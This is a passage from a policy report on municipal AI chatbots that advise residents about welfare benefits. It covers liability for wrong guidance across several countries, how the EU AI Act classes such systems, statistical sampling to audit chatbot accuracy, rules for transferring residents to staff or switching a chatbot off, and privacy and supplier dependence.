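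The questions differ for a tool that helps to make decisions. Copenhagen is developing software that drafts decisions on building applications, starting with allotment gardens, for a caseworker to check. In *Københavns Kommunes digitale byggesagsassistent 2.0 og andre AI-projekter* (2026), Folketingets Ombudsmand asks whether the model can carry out a legal analysis, how the city deals with automation bias and how often caseworkers follow the drafts. He also asks about unequal treatment, which he does not specifically raise with the municipalities about their chatbots. He should raise it with them too, because Rudzitis and Weißmüller found discriminatory replies in the Netherlands.

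Folketingets Ombudsmand's letter to the ministry, *Storskalaprojekter mv* (2026), covers three large national projects that the previous government agreed with the municipalities and regions in December 2025. One is a digital assistant for residents and businesses. The Ombudsman asks about its timetable, status and early results, which gives the ministry a chance to settle the questions about guidance and responsibility before the assistant is rolled out nationwide.

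### When wrong advice has consequences

The municipalities must also tell the ombudsman who is responsible for wrong guidance. The municipality is normally responsible to residents, because it cannot transfer its duty of guidance to a supplier. A resident's chances of having a loss remedied depend on the country and the type of error.

In Denmark, an authority that gives someone wrong guidance should, as far as the law allows, put them in the position they would have been in with correct guidance. Ankestyrelsen followed this rule when it decided in favour of the person whom a municipal service desk had turned away. A resident misled by a chatbot could make the same argument if they eventually applied and could prove what the chatbot had told them.

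Wrong advice seldom entitles anyone to a benefit that the law does not provide. If the chatbot's error makes Maja apply two months late, she can ask the municipality to treat her application as if it had arrived on time. But if she has 80,000 kroner in the bank, the municipality can refuse her even if the chatbot told her that savings don't matter.

Dutch law protects legitimate expectations. In a 2019 case about a roof terrace in Amsterdam, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State set out three steps:

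1. The authority must have said or done something from which the person could reasonably infer how it would use its powers in their case.
2. The statement must be attributable to the body that has the power to decide.
3. The person's expectation must outweigh the interests on the other side, such as those of neighbours or the public.

A chatbot's general explanation of the savings rule would probably fail at the first step, because it does not deal with the resident's own case. The principle also suits people whom an official promised too much, whereas the chatbot told Maja that she could not get help. She would gain nothing if the municipality honoured that statement. She needs a backdated application or compensation.

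Under chapter 3, section 3 of Sweden's Tort Liability Act, the state or a municipality must compensate people for purely financial loss when an authority negligently gives wrong information or advice, but only if there are special reasons. A court considers the kind of information, how closely it relates to the authority's field and the circumstances in which it was given. An answer about social assistance on a municipality's own website is closely related to the municipality's work, but the municipality could argue that the answer was general or that it had warned users to check it. A resident would also have to show negligence, which would be easier if the municipality had never tested the chatbot on questions about savings or had ignored an earlier complaint about the same answer.

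Norway's National Insurance Act addresses Maja's situation more directly. Under it, Nav can backdate some claims further than usual if the agency's misleading information kept a person from applying earlier. The rule covers national insurance benefits but not municipal social assistance.

No Dutch or Nordic judgment on advice from a municipal chatbot appears to be public. In the best-known case, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. The ruling concerned a private company and does not bind European courts, but a municipality would struggle to defend the airline's argument.

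In all of these countries, Maja would need evidence of the conversation. Zeist keeps its chats for three months, so a resident who learns about the error later may have only their own memory, unless they took a screenshot.

### Finland's statute

Finland has written some of these duties into law. Since the 2023 reform of automated decisions, its Act on the Provision of Digital Services has included a provision on chatbots that give guidance. In broad terms, an authority that uses such a chatbot must tell people they are exchanging messages with software and give them a way to get guidance from a person.

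The general duty to advise in Finland's Administrative Procedure Act also applies. Under Finnish law, a caller in the position of the ombudsman's employee in Odense could cite a rule written for automated guidance instead of deriving a right to human contact from general principles. The right to speak to a person helps most when a resident already doubts the answer.

### How the EU's AI Act classes these systems

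The AI Act regulates systems largely according to their intended purpose. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Besides the assessment of fundamental rights, requirements for these systems include risk management, logging, documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy.

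A chatbot that only explains benefit rules does not normally belong in this category. The main specific duty for providers of such a chatbot is disclosure. The European Commission explains that they must design the system so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The act makes an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The provider is often the supplier, but a municipality that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name can be the provider itself.

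In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a person is interacting with AI |
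| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III, including benefit eligibility |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the EU did not postpone the disclosure requirement for systems that interact with people. A municipal chatbot must therefore already meet it, while an AI system that assesses benefit claims has another year before the stricter rules apply. The EU delayed those rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

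The European Commission has also written guidelines on disclosure. It approved their content but stated that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were available (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 20 July 2026). The duty to disclose does not depend on the guidelines.

Disclosure is easy, as Doesburg's telephone assistant, Iris, shows, and it may make some residents more careful. But Maja would still not know that the answer had left out the exception for small savings.

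### "You probably do not qualify"

Suppose an assistant asks Maja about her income, savings and household, then replies, "You probably do not qualify for cash benefit." This reply is more than general information, but it is probably still not a decision under administrative law. It does not bind the municipality, and Maja can apply anyway. If she does, the municipality must assess her application properly.

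The website's design could change this. If a negative reply made the application form disappear, the assistant would in effect have refused Maja, and she would have a good argument for demanding a formal decision. The SCHUFA ruling is only partly helpful, because the bank in that case relied on the score, whereas Maja herself relies on the assistant's assessment.

Under the AI Act, the central issue is whether the chatbot evaluates a person's eligibility. A municipality could argue that the chatbot only helps the person understand the rules and that no official sees the result. The act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task and do not materially influence a decision.

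The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contains two useful comparisons from recruitment. A tool that helps a jobseeker adapt a CV is not high-risk under the recruitment category, because the jobseeker starts and manages it outside the employer's control and only the jobseeker receives its recommendations. But a system that targets job advertisements at particular people is high-risk, even though it rejects nobody, because it can affect who learns about a vacancy.

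Maja's assistant resembles both the CV tool and the targeted advertisements. As with the CV tool, she starts the conversation and only she sees the result, but the municipality controls the assistant and would later decide on her application. Like the advertisements, the assistant influences who applies. This second similarity is more important, because a wrong "probably not" can make someone miss out on a benefit before any official has seen their name.

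Profiling could rule out the exemption. Under the act, a system in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's economic situation. An assistant that links Maja's income to her identity and predicts whether she will qualify comes close to this definition. The argument that it profiles her is weaker if she remains anonymous.

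A municipality that deliberately builds such an assistant should therefore expect it to count as high-risk. This is not certain, because the comparisons come from another field and the guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even then, a court can reject the Commission's interpretation.

The table applies this reasoning to four versions of an AI assistant.

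| What the assistant does | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Explains the savings rule and its exception to everyone | Information; disclosure required |
| Asks about Maja's finances and tells only her that she probably does not qualify | Probably high-risk, but disputed |
| Sends that assessment to a caseworker who relies on it | High-risk, even though a person signs the decision |
| Refuses her application itself | High-risk, and also an automated decision |

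The third row follows from the Commission's general approach. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not exempt a system from the high-risk category.

A chatbot built on a language model may not keep to its intended purpose. A municipality may instruct it to give only general information, but it may still tell a resident who mentions her savings that she does not qualify for a benefit. One such reply is an error and does not by itself make the chatbot high-risk. But if such replies appear in the logs every day and the municipality changes nothing, its claim that the chatbot only informs people becomes much harder to believe.

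An online form with fixed questions could give Maja the same reply, with the same mistake, without falling under the AI Act, because the act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The municipality would owe her correct guidance whether it used the form or a chatbot.

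## Which oversight mechanisms transfer to conversational assistants?

Some mechanisms that exposed faults in welfare automation rely on features that a chat lacks, such as a written decision. Whether a mechanism transfers depends on what failure it caught in the earlier systems and whether the feature that made it work also exists in a conversation. If that feature is missing, the municipality has to build something else that catches the same failure.

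| Mechanism | Failure it caught or could have caught | What made it work | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named purpose and legal basis | SyRI's almost unlimited use of data | A court could compare the system with a written law | Transfers |
| Impact assessment before purchase | Obvious proxies, such as language skills in Rotterdam | The authority could still change or drop the plan | Transfers |
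| Consultation with benefit recipients | Amsterdam's plan to screen every applicant | Recipients knew things that officials did not | Transfers |
| Public registration | A Dutch benefits algorithm missing from the register | Outsiders knew what to ask about | Transfers |
| Power to stop | Smart Check's failed pilot | One politician could end it | Transfers |
| Access to source code | Straight-line distances in Gothenburg | The code determined the output | Needs rebuilding |
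| Bias testing | Extra checks on innocent Swedish women | Investigators knew the outcome for people chosen at random | Needs rebuilding |
| Appeal | Wrong individual decisions | The person had a written decision | Needs rebuilding |
| Official approves each output | Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County | Staff had time and other information before acting | Fails |

### What transfers with little change

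A chatbot's stated purpose might be to explain who can apply for social assistance and how, and to put people in touch with a caseworker. Staff can then work out which questions it must answer, that it does not need anyone's identity number, and that it has failed if an eligible person gives up. If the stated purpose is to modernise services, almost any result counts as success.

TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, reports that municipal AI projects often start from a wish to innovate and less often from an analysis that finds AI to be the best solution. Divosa (2024), the association of Dutch social services managers, surveyed obstacles to using AI. Respondents named privacy most often (78%), followed by a lack of knowledge and skills (69%). Only 19% named uncertainty about what AI would add. TNO's observation suggests that many of the others have not examined what AI would add, though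 some may find the benefits obvious.

Impact assessments have a poor record in welfare, partly because teams complete them before a system has produced any results. This is easier to fix for a chatbot, because an authority can test it with 200 questions before signing a contract without wrong replies harming anyone, whereas it can learn how often a risk score is wrong only by investigating real people.

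*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The researchers put 287 questions to it twice, once with an archive of vetted articles as its source and once with the open web. Five experts then reviewed the answers over about eight weeks. They objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers they reviewed, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the archive's articles far less often, and only because of their age. But the archive ended in 2013, so it often lacked an answer, and the model then declined to give one. These rates do not apply to questions about benefits, but a municipality could use the same method to find gaps in its website before it buys anything.

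Consultation may work better for a chatbot than it did for Smart Check, because recipients can try the system themselves. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports interviews about applying for American food assistance. Participants read a simulated rejection letter, asked an assistant questions, and said whether they would prefer it or a caseworker, and why. EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant* describes meetings in Denmark between February and December 2026 about hopes and concerns for the planned national assistant. A municipality should recruit benefit recipients specifically, since other people tend to misjudge their views. It should also ask them early enough that they can still choose longer telephone hours instead of a chatbot.

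Registration transfers easily, but many municipalities don't register their chatbots. Bouwer reports that 19 of the 36 Dutch municipal chatbots that Hamstra and Ernst tested were in the national register. *GOV.UK Chat*, an entry from Britain's technology department (DSIT), is more informative. It gives the exact model version and the 12-month storage period for questions and answers, and describes the team's testing.

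Even this entry gives no accuracy figure. It says under "human review" that users can check the linked pages, and under "appeals" that the tool makes no decisions. Both statements are true, but they give someone who received a wrong answer no way to get it corrected. For a chatbot, the form should state how a resident can report an error and who will correct it.

New York shows why somebody needs the power to stop a chatbot and clear grounds for using it. The Markup reported that the city's chatbot for businesses had told journalists, for example, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving of about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It had stayed online for almost two years after the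 first reports, and it took a change of mayor and a budget shortfall to end it.

Switching off a chatbot should be easier than switching off a benefits system, because no payment depends on it. But residents then need somebody to call. *Can AI Replace Government Jobs?* (Reid, 2026) reports that the Dutch government plans to use AI to help cut 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total. The plan concerns central government, but a municipality that made similar cuts in its contact centre would have too few staff to take residents' calls if it switched its chatbot off.

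### From source code to logs

For oversight, a chatbot's instructions, source documents, version history and logs together take the place of source code. The instructions alone can mislead an outside reader. When Einarsson and colleagues gave their model a list of trusted websites to prefer, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%, far less than someone who had read only the instruction would have expected.

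Outsiders also need a practical way to ask an assistant many questions. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) compared its own chatbots with an existing one that had no interface for automated testing. The researchers had to type every question and collect every answer by hand, so they cut their test of inappropriate requests to 61 questions. A municipality can avoid this by requiring a test interface in the contract and giving auditors and researchers access to the interface.

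The best example of such an audit also comes from New York, where the city's auditor questioned the chatbot directly and examined the responsible agency's figures. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the chatbot said it had no information on business waste, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors repeated the question. The agency's weekly report for the same summer recorded no inconsistent answers.

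The agency claimed more than 95% accuracy, but it had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of the larger number of questions asked. With all questions included, the weekly rates for August 2025 were between 84.8% and 92.7%. Only 70 users gave feedback in two months with more than 2,200 questions, and 50 of them (71%) were dissatisfied. People with complaints may be more likely to respond, so that percentage may overstate dissatisfaction among all users. But the agency divided complaints by all questions, which counts everyone who stayed silent as satisfied.

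The agency disagreed with all seven of the auditor's recommendations, including one for structured testing of the chatbot. Auditors can therefore measure how well a chatbot answers, but they cannot make the agency improve it.

### Comparing answers between residents

A risk score harms a group by flagging its innocent members too often, while a chatbot can do so by giving them more wrong answers, more refusals or less complete advice. The New York auditors got no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". They warned that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

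*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested for this problem with 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and found that models' answers changed with how the person asking wrote. A municipality can run a similar test by keeping the facts of a question constant and changing the language, spelling or name. Outsiders can run such tests too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) audits Amazon's shopping assistant using only the public app.

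In one respect, fairness is easier to achieve with a conversational assistant than in fraud detection. When groups differ in how often they make wrongful claims, a risk score cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once. But the savings limit is the same for everyone, and an assistant can answer better in Somali without answering worse in Danish, so the municipality does not have to choose which group should bear more of the errors.

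Real conversations are harder to compare because groups ask about different things. If Somali speakers ask more often about residence requirements, which are complicated, they may get worse answers even if the chatbot handles both languages equally well. Asking the same test questions in both languages shows whether the difference comes from the language or the topic. The municipality should still correct the answers about residence requirements, since the people who ask about them receive worse guidance either way.

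### From appeal to bulk correction

Peart (2026) tested three American city chatbots. One responded to a question about homelessness policy by asking for a street address. Peart found that residents had no way to challenge the chatbots' answers. A simple remedy is a button that gives residents a copy of the conversation with the date, a reference number and the software version. If Maja applies late because of a wrong answer, she can then prove what the chatbot told her.

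An individual correction does not help anyone else, just as Nav's reversal of one benefit reduction left its software unchanged. A chatbot with good logs could do better. Suppose Maja reports in May that the chatbot left out the exception for small savings. The municipality could then:

1. correct the web page or the instructions and test the question again
2. find every conversation in which the software received a similar question or retrieved the same passage
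3. have a caseworker identify those with the same error
4. contact the people who left a phone number or were logged in, and offer to treat their applications as if they had arrived on time

A language model phrases the same error in different ways, so a search for the exact wording would miss many cases. Suppose a broader search finds 400 conversations about savings, 60 of which contain the error, and staff can contact only 25 of those 60 residents directly. A notice on the website and in the chat window might reach some of the other 35, and caseworkers could ask late applicants whether they had used the chatbot. The Danish property tax agency could trace every task its robot had completed, but when chats are anonymous, an agency cannot trace and correct every case.

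### Why officials cannot approve every answer

Many municipal policies on AI still rely on an official's judgment. Gemeente Beuningen (2025), for example, states that officials compare an AI system's output with the specific situation and take all relevant facts into account. Officials can do this for a draft decision, though the experiments on human review show that people often miss errors. In a chat, no official checks the answer before the resident reads it.

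A municipality could delay each answer until a caseworker has checked it. With 50,000 conversations a year and five minutes per answer, checking would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two and a half full-time posts, which a large city could pay for. But checking an answer properly involves most of the work of answering the question.

Officials can instead approve the texts that a chatbot uses. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that handled 89% of 380 real queries with fixed templates. A language model wrote the remaining replies, and another program checked that every fee or period of validity in a reply appeared in the official record.

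Two analysts who had not helped develop the system found no invented fees in the 40 model-written answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 8.8% and the system's designer wrote the study. A check on numbers would catch an invented savings limit but not a missing exception, so it can replace only part of a good caseworker's review.

### A worked example: 50,000 conversations a year

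Suppose a municipality's assistant answers 50,000 questions a year about social assistance. If it matches the 90% accuracy reported for GOV.UK Chat, about 5,000 of those answers will be inaccurate. Most of these may only be incomplete, so the municipality needs a separate category for serious errors, those that could stop an eligible person from applying, make someone miss a deadline or cost them money.

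Every quarter, staff draw 300 answers at random and a caseworker checks them against the rules. If the caseworker finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. If 1% of all answers were seriously wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The table gives the upper limits, at 95% confidence, for samples that contain serious errors.

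| Serious errors in 300 answers | True rate is probably below | Equivalent in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 800 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1,300 |

Even if a sample contains no serious errors, there could therefore still be almost 500 a year. The same method gives an upper limit of about 7% for the 40 Mexican answers. Cruz Degante's 8.8% comes from a slightly stricter calculation.

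The sample gives a rougher estimate of overall accuracy. If 270 of the 300 answers are accurate, the true figure is probably between 87% and 93%, which means 3,300 to 6,700 inaccurate answers a year. A rise from 89% to 91% between two quarters is not evidence of improvement.

Comparing groups requires checking far more answers. Suppose 10% of answers in Danish and 15% of answers in Arabic are inaccurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the municipality must check about 680 answers in each language. With 300 in each, it would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. A municipality with only 200 Arabic conversations a year cannot detect the gap reliably from logs, so it should ask the chatbot the same test questions in both languages. This usually takes fewer answers, because the questions are equally difficult in each.

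At five minutes per answer, four quarterly samples take 100 hours a year and one language comparison takes 113. These calculations assume that staff draw the sample from all questions, including those the chatbot refused to answer, and that the caseworker recognises serious errors. A second person should check part of the sample independently to see how often the two reviewers disagree.

By sampling conversations, staff can estimate how common errors are, but they find few of the people affected. A quarterly sample of 300 covers 2.4% of conversations, so staff would probably never read Maja's. She still needs the transcript and the search for similar cases.

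### Questions from benefits lawyers

A random sample may contain no questions from people who face eviction the next day. The municipality can cover such rare but dangerous cases with a fixed test set, perhaps 200 questions that benefits lawyers and caseworkers write together. For each question, they list what a good answer must include, what it must not say, and whether the chatbot should transfer the person. The answer to Maja's question must mention that the municipality can disregard small savings and must not say that she does not qualify.

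Staff should ask each question several times and in different words, since New York's chatbot gave different answers to the same question. They should also withhold some test questions from the supplier, which could otherwise correct those answers and leave similar ones wrong. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says its team avoids fixes aimed at specific queries because every improvement must work across all topics. The team tests changes automatically against model answers, has experts read conversations, and monitors the live service. Its criteria include factual accuracy, completeness and reliability.

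The municipality should repeat the test whenever the law, the benefit rates, the website, the instructions or the model changes. After a change in the law, the lawyers must first update the expected answers, or the chatbot will be marked correct for explaining the old rule.

### When to transfer and when to stop

Municipalities can write rules for transferring residents to an employee. A reasonable set would apply when a resident:

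- asks for a person, without having to enter an identity number
- mentions a deadline, an eviction or having no money for food
- wants to complain about a decision
- asks whether they personally qualify
- has received two replies that did not answer the question

New York's city government proposed a similar rule for businesses in October 2026. According to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), companies would have to tell customers that they are using an automated system, let them speak to a person, and avoid repeatedly sending them to menus that don't answer their questions. In Tlaxcala, 53% of people left when the assistant offered a menu to clarify their question. Some may have found what they needed in the menu, but a municipality that counts every clarified question as resolved will overestimate how many people it helps.

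A right to speak to an employee is of little use if nobody answers the phone. *Due Process on Hold* compares two ways to estimate how many employees four American call centres need to handle food assistance calls. The standard formula assumes that callers who give up never call again. In the most extreme case, the formula gave an estimate of 8 employees, while a model that included repeat calls gave 52. For another centre the two estimates were almost the same, so the size of the error varies greatly. A municipality should count repeat calls before it reduces its staff.

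Stopping criteria work best if the municipality writes them before launch, names the person who must act and keeps a telephone line as a fallback. For the assistant with 50,000 conversations, these might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot repeatedly tells eligible people they cannot apply | Switch off the topic the same day |
| Seven or more serious errors in a sample of 300 | Switch off the assistant until it passes a new test |
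| An important test question fails after an update | Return to the previous version |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Switch off the assistant until staff have repeated the test |

The threshold of seven assumes that the municipality tolerates a serious error rate of 1%. At that rate, only about 3% of samples would contain seven or more serious errors, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The municipality could reasonably choose a stricter limit. Whatever the limit, it should correct every serious error it finds.

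### The cost for small municipalities

A small town has to check almost as many conversations as a city, even though it has fewer. With 2,000 a year, it would need to check about 280 to reach the same conclusion as a city that checks 300. If one employee maintains the website and also answers the phone, this work may cost more than the chatbot saves. Hamstra and Ernst also found that the labour a chatbot requires can cancel out the low price of the technology.

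Municipalities that share an assistant can share most of the testing. A municipal association such as KL or VNG could pay lawyers to write the questions on national law, and each town could add perhaps 30 about its own forms and opening hours. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* provides a public set of 22,066 questions and answers for Britain, and ODI is releasing the code. Danish or Dutch municipalities could reuse the code but would need their own questions and answers.

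Better protocols may also make checking cheaper. In June, UC Irvine (2026) announced funding to develop methods and tools for evaluating city chatbots. Bill Maurer, its dean of social sciences, said that municipal oversight still focuses on basic operational metrics rather than on whether the systems help residents understand their rights. A municipality that cannot afford to check a language model's answers, even by sharing the cost with its neighbours, should limit its chatbot to prewritten answers and links, or spend the money on its website and telephone line.

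### The privacy of stored chats

Correcting errors requires keeping records of chats, which may contain sensitive details. A municipality can reduce the risk of storing such details by rejecting some personal data first. GOV.UK Chat looks for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. According to the Algorithm Register, Wijchen's chatbot warns residents who enter personal data and does not send the message to OpenAI, which deletes the messages it does receive after 30 days. Filters like these can recognise a phone number, but they would miss sensitive messages that contain no such pattern, such as "my ex has found our new address".

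It is difficult to decide how long to store chats. If Maja discovers the error after four months, a municipality that deletes chats after three cannot help her. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the pilot in the government's app, says that users can see their past conversations and that the service keeps them for 12 months, even if users clear their history.

A municipality could keep full conversations for a few months, then delete the residents' messages and keep the chatbot's answers, sources and version for longer. Residents could save their own copies. They could also choose to leave a phone number so the municipality could call them to correct a wrong answer, but it couldn't call those who stayed anonymous.

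The municipality should also ban the use of chats to look for fraud, and enforce the ban by denying investigators access to them. Dutch childcare benefit staff could use helpers' notes to look for fraud. Residents who suspect that their chats will be used the same way will not tell a chatbot about their savings, so it cannot give them the right advice.

### Dependence on suppliers

A supplier can replace a model, raise its price or withdraw it. The contract should therefore require notice of changes, access to the old version while staff test the new one, and logs in a format other systems can read.

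Technical choices can also help. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *GovChat-NL/GAIMS* describes open-source software that can connect to different language models. Municipal staff in Meierijstad now use it, and the municipality runs it on its own server, although Microsoft hosts some of the models. Tlaxcala uses small models on one local server without specialised graphics processors. Half of its replies took less than 0.7 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 30 seconds, and it served few users at a time.

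The test set matters more than any of these arrangements. A municipality that owns its test questions and expected answers can try a cheaper or locally run model and learn within days whether it is good enough. Without them, it has to rely on the supplier's word, so even if its software makes switching easy, it cannot tell whether the new model is worse.

### Residents who would ask ChatGPT instead

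The most serious objection to strict oversight is that residents will use other chatbots while a municipality perfects its own. People already ask commercial assistants about benefit eligibility, as *CIVI* (2026) points out, and ChatGPT outperformed every Dutch municipal system in Rudzitis and Weißmüller's comparison. If a municipality switches off an assistant that is right 90% of the time, some residents may turn to one that is right less often, and the municipality will have no log of what that assistant told them.

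This is a good argument against demanding zero errors, but it is no reason to stop measuring errors. A municipality could put its test questions to two commercial assistants whenever it tests its own chatbot. If its chatbot does better, the municipality has a reason to keep it despite some mistakes. If the commercial assistants are consistently better, the municipality should ask what its chatbot adds besides a transfer to staff and the ability to correct errors. Results from other countries cannot replace this comparison. *CIVI* tests ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about public information, and warns that a model's accuracy in one country does not show how reliable it is elsewhere.

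The municipality can also improve answers it doesn't control. If its web page puts the exception for small savings directly below the main rule, with a date and the current amount, any assistant that retrieves the page is more likely to receive both. An assistant may still not retrieve it. The Icelandic system with open web search never cited the national public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. But the change takes little work, and it also helps residents who read the page.
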